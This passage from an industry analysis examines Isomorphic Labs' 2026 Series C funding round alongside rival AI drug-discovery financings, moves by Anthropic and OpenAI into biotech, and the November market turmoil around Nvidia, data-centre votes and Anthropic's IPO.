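Most AI drug companies raise far less than Isomorphic Labs did. BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026) found that about 24% of the biotechs that disclosed a venture round in the first half of 2026 described themselves as using AI. These companies raised seven of the 14 rounds worth $200 million or more, so an AI company was about three times as likely as another biotech to get one. But the median AI round was smaller than the median for other biotechs.

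Eluri reported after the Series C that investors in the sector say companies can no longer raise money just by calling themselves AI companies, and that money is going to companies with drugs in trials. The first-half data mostly support this. In BioPharma Dive's count, 42 of the 68 rounds went to a company already testing a drug in people. Mike Nelson, a partner at the law firm Cooley, told BioSpace that early-stage financings were on pace for their lowest annual count since before the pandemic. Robert Stanislaro of FTI Consulting said of the industry in general that investors were "recalibrating their measures of confidence, not expanding their tolerance for risk".

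Isomorphic is an obvious exception, and analysts disagree about why. Ben Zercher of PitchBook credits its connection to Alphabet and DeepMind. Sharad Chandra Vinayak of the research firm DelveInsight told BioSpace that investors have preferred platforms to companies with a single drug in 2026, and that Isomorphic is the best example of the trend. Zercher's explanation fits the numbers better. Most of the rounds went to companies with a drug in trials, and the median AI company raised less than its peers, which would be strange if investors generally preferred platforms. There are a few other exceptions, though, including NewLimit, which uses AI to design treatments for ageing cells. It raised the second-largest private round of the half-year and does not expect to start a trial until 2027.

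### What rivals raised and what they sell

Four other AI drug companies announced large private rounds between July and November. *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026) reports Chai Discovery's round, and *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum) reports the other three.

| Company | Month | Amount | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai Discovery | July | $400 million | Models of molecular structure, including Chai-1 |
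| Enveda | September | $311 million | Finds drugs with its own AI platform; two have early clinical results |
| Pathos AI | October | $237 million | AI agents that guide cancer trials and the choice of patients |
| Boltz | November | $110 million | Open structure models, and paid access for drug companies |

Together they raised about $1.06 billion, a little over a fifth of the Series C.

Boltz is Isomorphic's most direct competitor and announced its own round the day after Isomorphic did. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its Boltz-2 model did far worse than IsoDDE in Isomorphic's antibody tests, but anyone can use it. Dogum reports that Boltz has partnerships with six of the world's 20 largest drug companies and that its paying customers' use of the models has grown fiftyfold since June. Isomorphic has announced four such partners. The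 arrangements differ because Boltz mainly supplies models for drug companies' own chemists to use, rather than designing the molecules itself. If drug companies find that they can do most of the design in-house with an open model, they will have less reason to pay Isomorphic a royalty.

Andreessen Horowitz invested in both companies, as a new investor in Isomorphic and a returning one in Boltz. It could reasonably believe that both will succeed, but investing in an open competitor in the same week suggests that it isn't convinced IsoDDE's lead is permanent.

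Pathos's lead investor was a drug company, Bristol Myers Squibb, while Isomorphic has named no drug company as a backer. Pathos also works on choosing the right patients for a trial, which could improve Phase 2 results.

In China, Insilico has signed a larger partnership deal than any whose terms Isomorphic has disclosed. Huxiu reports that Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico $115 million upfront, more than Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic, and up to about $2.75 billion in total. Insilico already had trial results by then, which may explain the difference.

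#### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent AI laboratories, entered the field in 2026, and Anthropic has gone further. In April, it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that had been working in secret, reportedly for about $400 million in stock. In October, it disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, whose programmes became Anthropic's first in-house drug development. It also works with Enveda. OpenAI released a life-sciences model called GPT-Rosalind, backs Chai Discovery, and in October agreed to buy Orchestra Bio, whose technology should help AI agents connect scientific findings with decisions about which drugs to develop.

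These efforts overlap only partly with Isomorphic's. General-purpose models are good at reading papers, planning experiments and writing code, while IsoDDE predicts how molecules fit together. A drug company could use both. The overlap will grow if Isomorphic's agents become as important as the company suggested in November, and OpenAI and Anthropic have far more experience of building agents. They could also compete with IsoDDE without developing an equivalent, by having their agents run specialised models such as Boltz-2.

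Dogum, who edits a trade publication on drug discovery, is optimistic about getting better drugs faster but "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, because too much of biology is still unknown.

### The turmoil of November

Isomorphic announced its round in a bad month for the AI industry. Jensen wrote that the downfall of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and election results showing voters' anger at data centres had triggered "a reckoning for the industry" and a wider sell-off of technology shares. Nvidia makes most of the chips AI companies use.

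Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports about personal conduct, and the company reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Forbes had published a timeline of the scandal by 16 November, so Huang must have left between 10 and 16 November. The table lists these events alongside the financing.

| Date | AI industry | Isomorphic |
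|---|---|---|
| 8 October | – | Bloomberg reports early talks at $40 billion to $50 billion |
| 4 November | Washington Post reports that voters passed more than 20 measures to ban or restrict data centres | Bloomberg reports a $5 billion round at about $50 billion |
| 10–16 November | Huang leaves Nvidia | – |
| 17 November | Technology shares have been falling | Announces the Series C |
| 18 November | Boltz announces $110 million | – |
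| 19 November | Anthropic goes public | Announces the Merck partnership |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang | – |

Anthropic's IPO is the best evidence that investors kept buying AI shares despite the turmoil, although they were nervous about the price of AI companies. It was the largest IPO on record. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported a base offering of about $81 billion, 16 times the Series C, and a gain of 17% on the first day. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but later recovered.

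### "Very secure compute pipelines"

Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines". Dina linked the remark to some AI companies' worries about the trouble at Nvidia.

The company has not disclosed which chips it uses, how many it has or who supplies them. The most likely supplier is Google, which designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and rents them to other companies. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on these chips. If Isomorphic relies mainly on them, it depends on Nvidia much less than most AI companies do, which would explain Hassabis's confidence. This is a guess, but a fairly safe one given who owns the company. The only source of computing power on record is the supercomputer access that the British government promised when it invested in May.

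Huang's resignation was perhaps never a very serious danger, because chip factories keep running when a chief executive leaves, and he was back within two weeks. The votes against data centres could matter more, because they limit where Google and others can build, and a shortage of sites would eventually make computing more expensive for everyone.

Isomorphic also probably needs far fewer chips than a company that runs a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people. Aureka trained OpenDDE mostly on 400 chips, although models of whole cells may need many more.

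### Why the round closed anyway

The simplest explanation is the timing. Bloomberg reported talks more than a month before the announcement, and by 4 November the size and approximate price were settled enough to leak. Huang was still running Nvidia then, and the votes on data centres had only just taken place. The investors had presumably done most of their research by then. This explanation is an inference, since the deal had not closed and they could still have asked for a lower price or withdrawn. They may have asked for a lower price, as the final valuation is unknown. But the amount did not shrink, and a venture firm that abandons a deal over two weeks of bad headlines would find it harder to win the next one.

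Isomorphic Labs confirmed that its parent, Alphabet, had invested again. This very likely reassured the other investors, whose worst fear in a market panic would be that nobody would fund the next round. Alphabet has the money to do so, but an AI slump could still hurt it, since it is one of the industry's biggest spenders and its own shares could fall with the rest.

A third possible reason is that Isomorphic's income will not depend on selling chatbots. Patients with cancer will need treatment whether or not businesses keep paying for AI assistants, and regulators will judge the drugs on their trial results. This may have influenced the investors, but that is an inference, and it can explain only part of what happened. The reported price depends heavily on the belief that AI will make drug discovery much more productive. If investors lost that belief, Isomorphic's valuation would fall even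 if demand for medicines had not changed. The price outside investors eventually get for their shares will also depend on investor sentiment about AI at the time.

Biotech investors, at least, were optimistic. Seven of the nine companies that went public in October were in biopharma, according to Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*, and all three that planned to go public in the second week of November were broadly in the same field. BioPharma Dive had found in July that most of the year's new biotech shares were trading above their IPO price. An investor worried about AI could therefore still have seen Isomorphic as a drug company and found a healthy market for its shares. However, none of those listed companies was valued nearly as highly, and most biotechs that raised money had a treatment in clinical trials.

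The early start of the talks and investors' continuing demand for leading AI companies seem enough to explain the round. Venture firms invest money that their own backers have already committed, so a fall in share prices does not immediately leave them short of cash. Boltz and Anthropic both raised money within two days of Isomorphic, one privately and the other from the stock market, despite its supposed retreat. Alphabet's backing probably mattered more to the round's size and price than to whether it survived the events of November.
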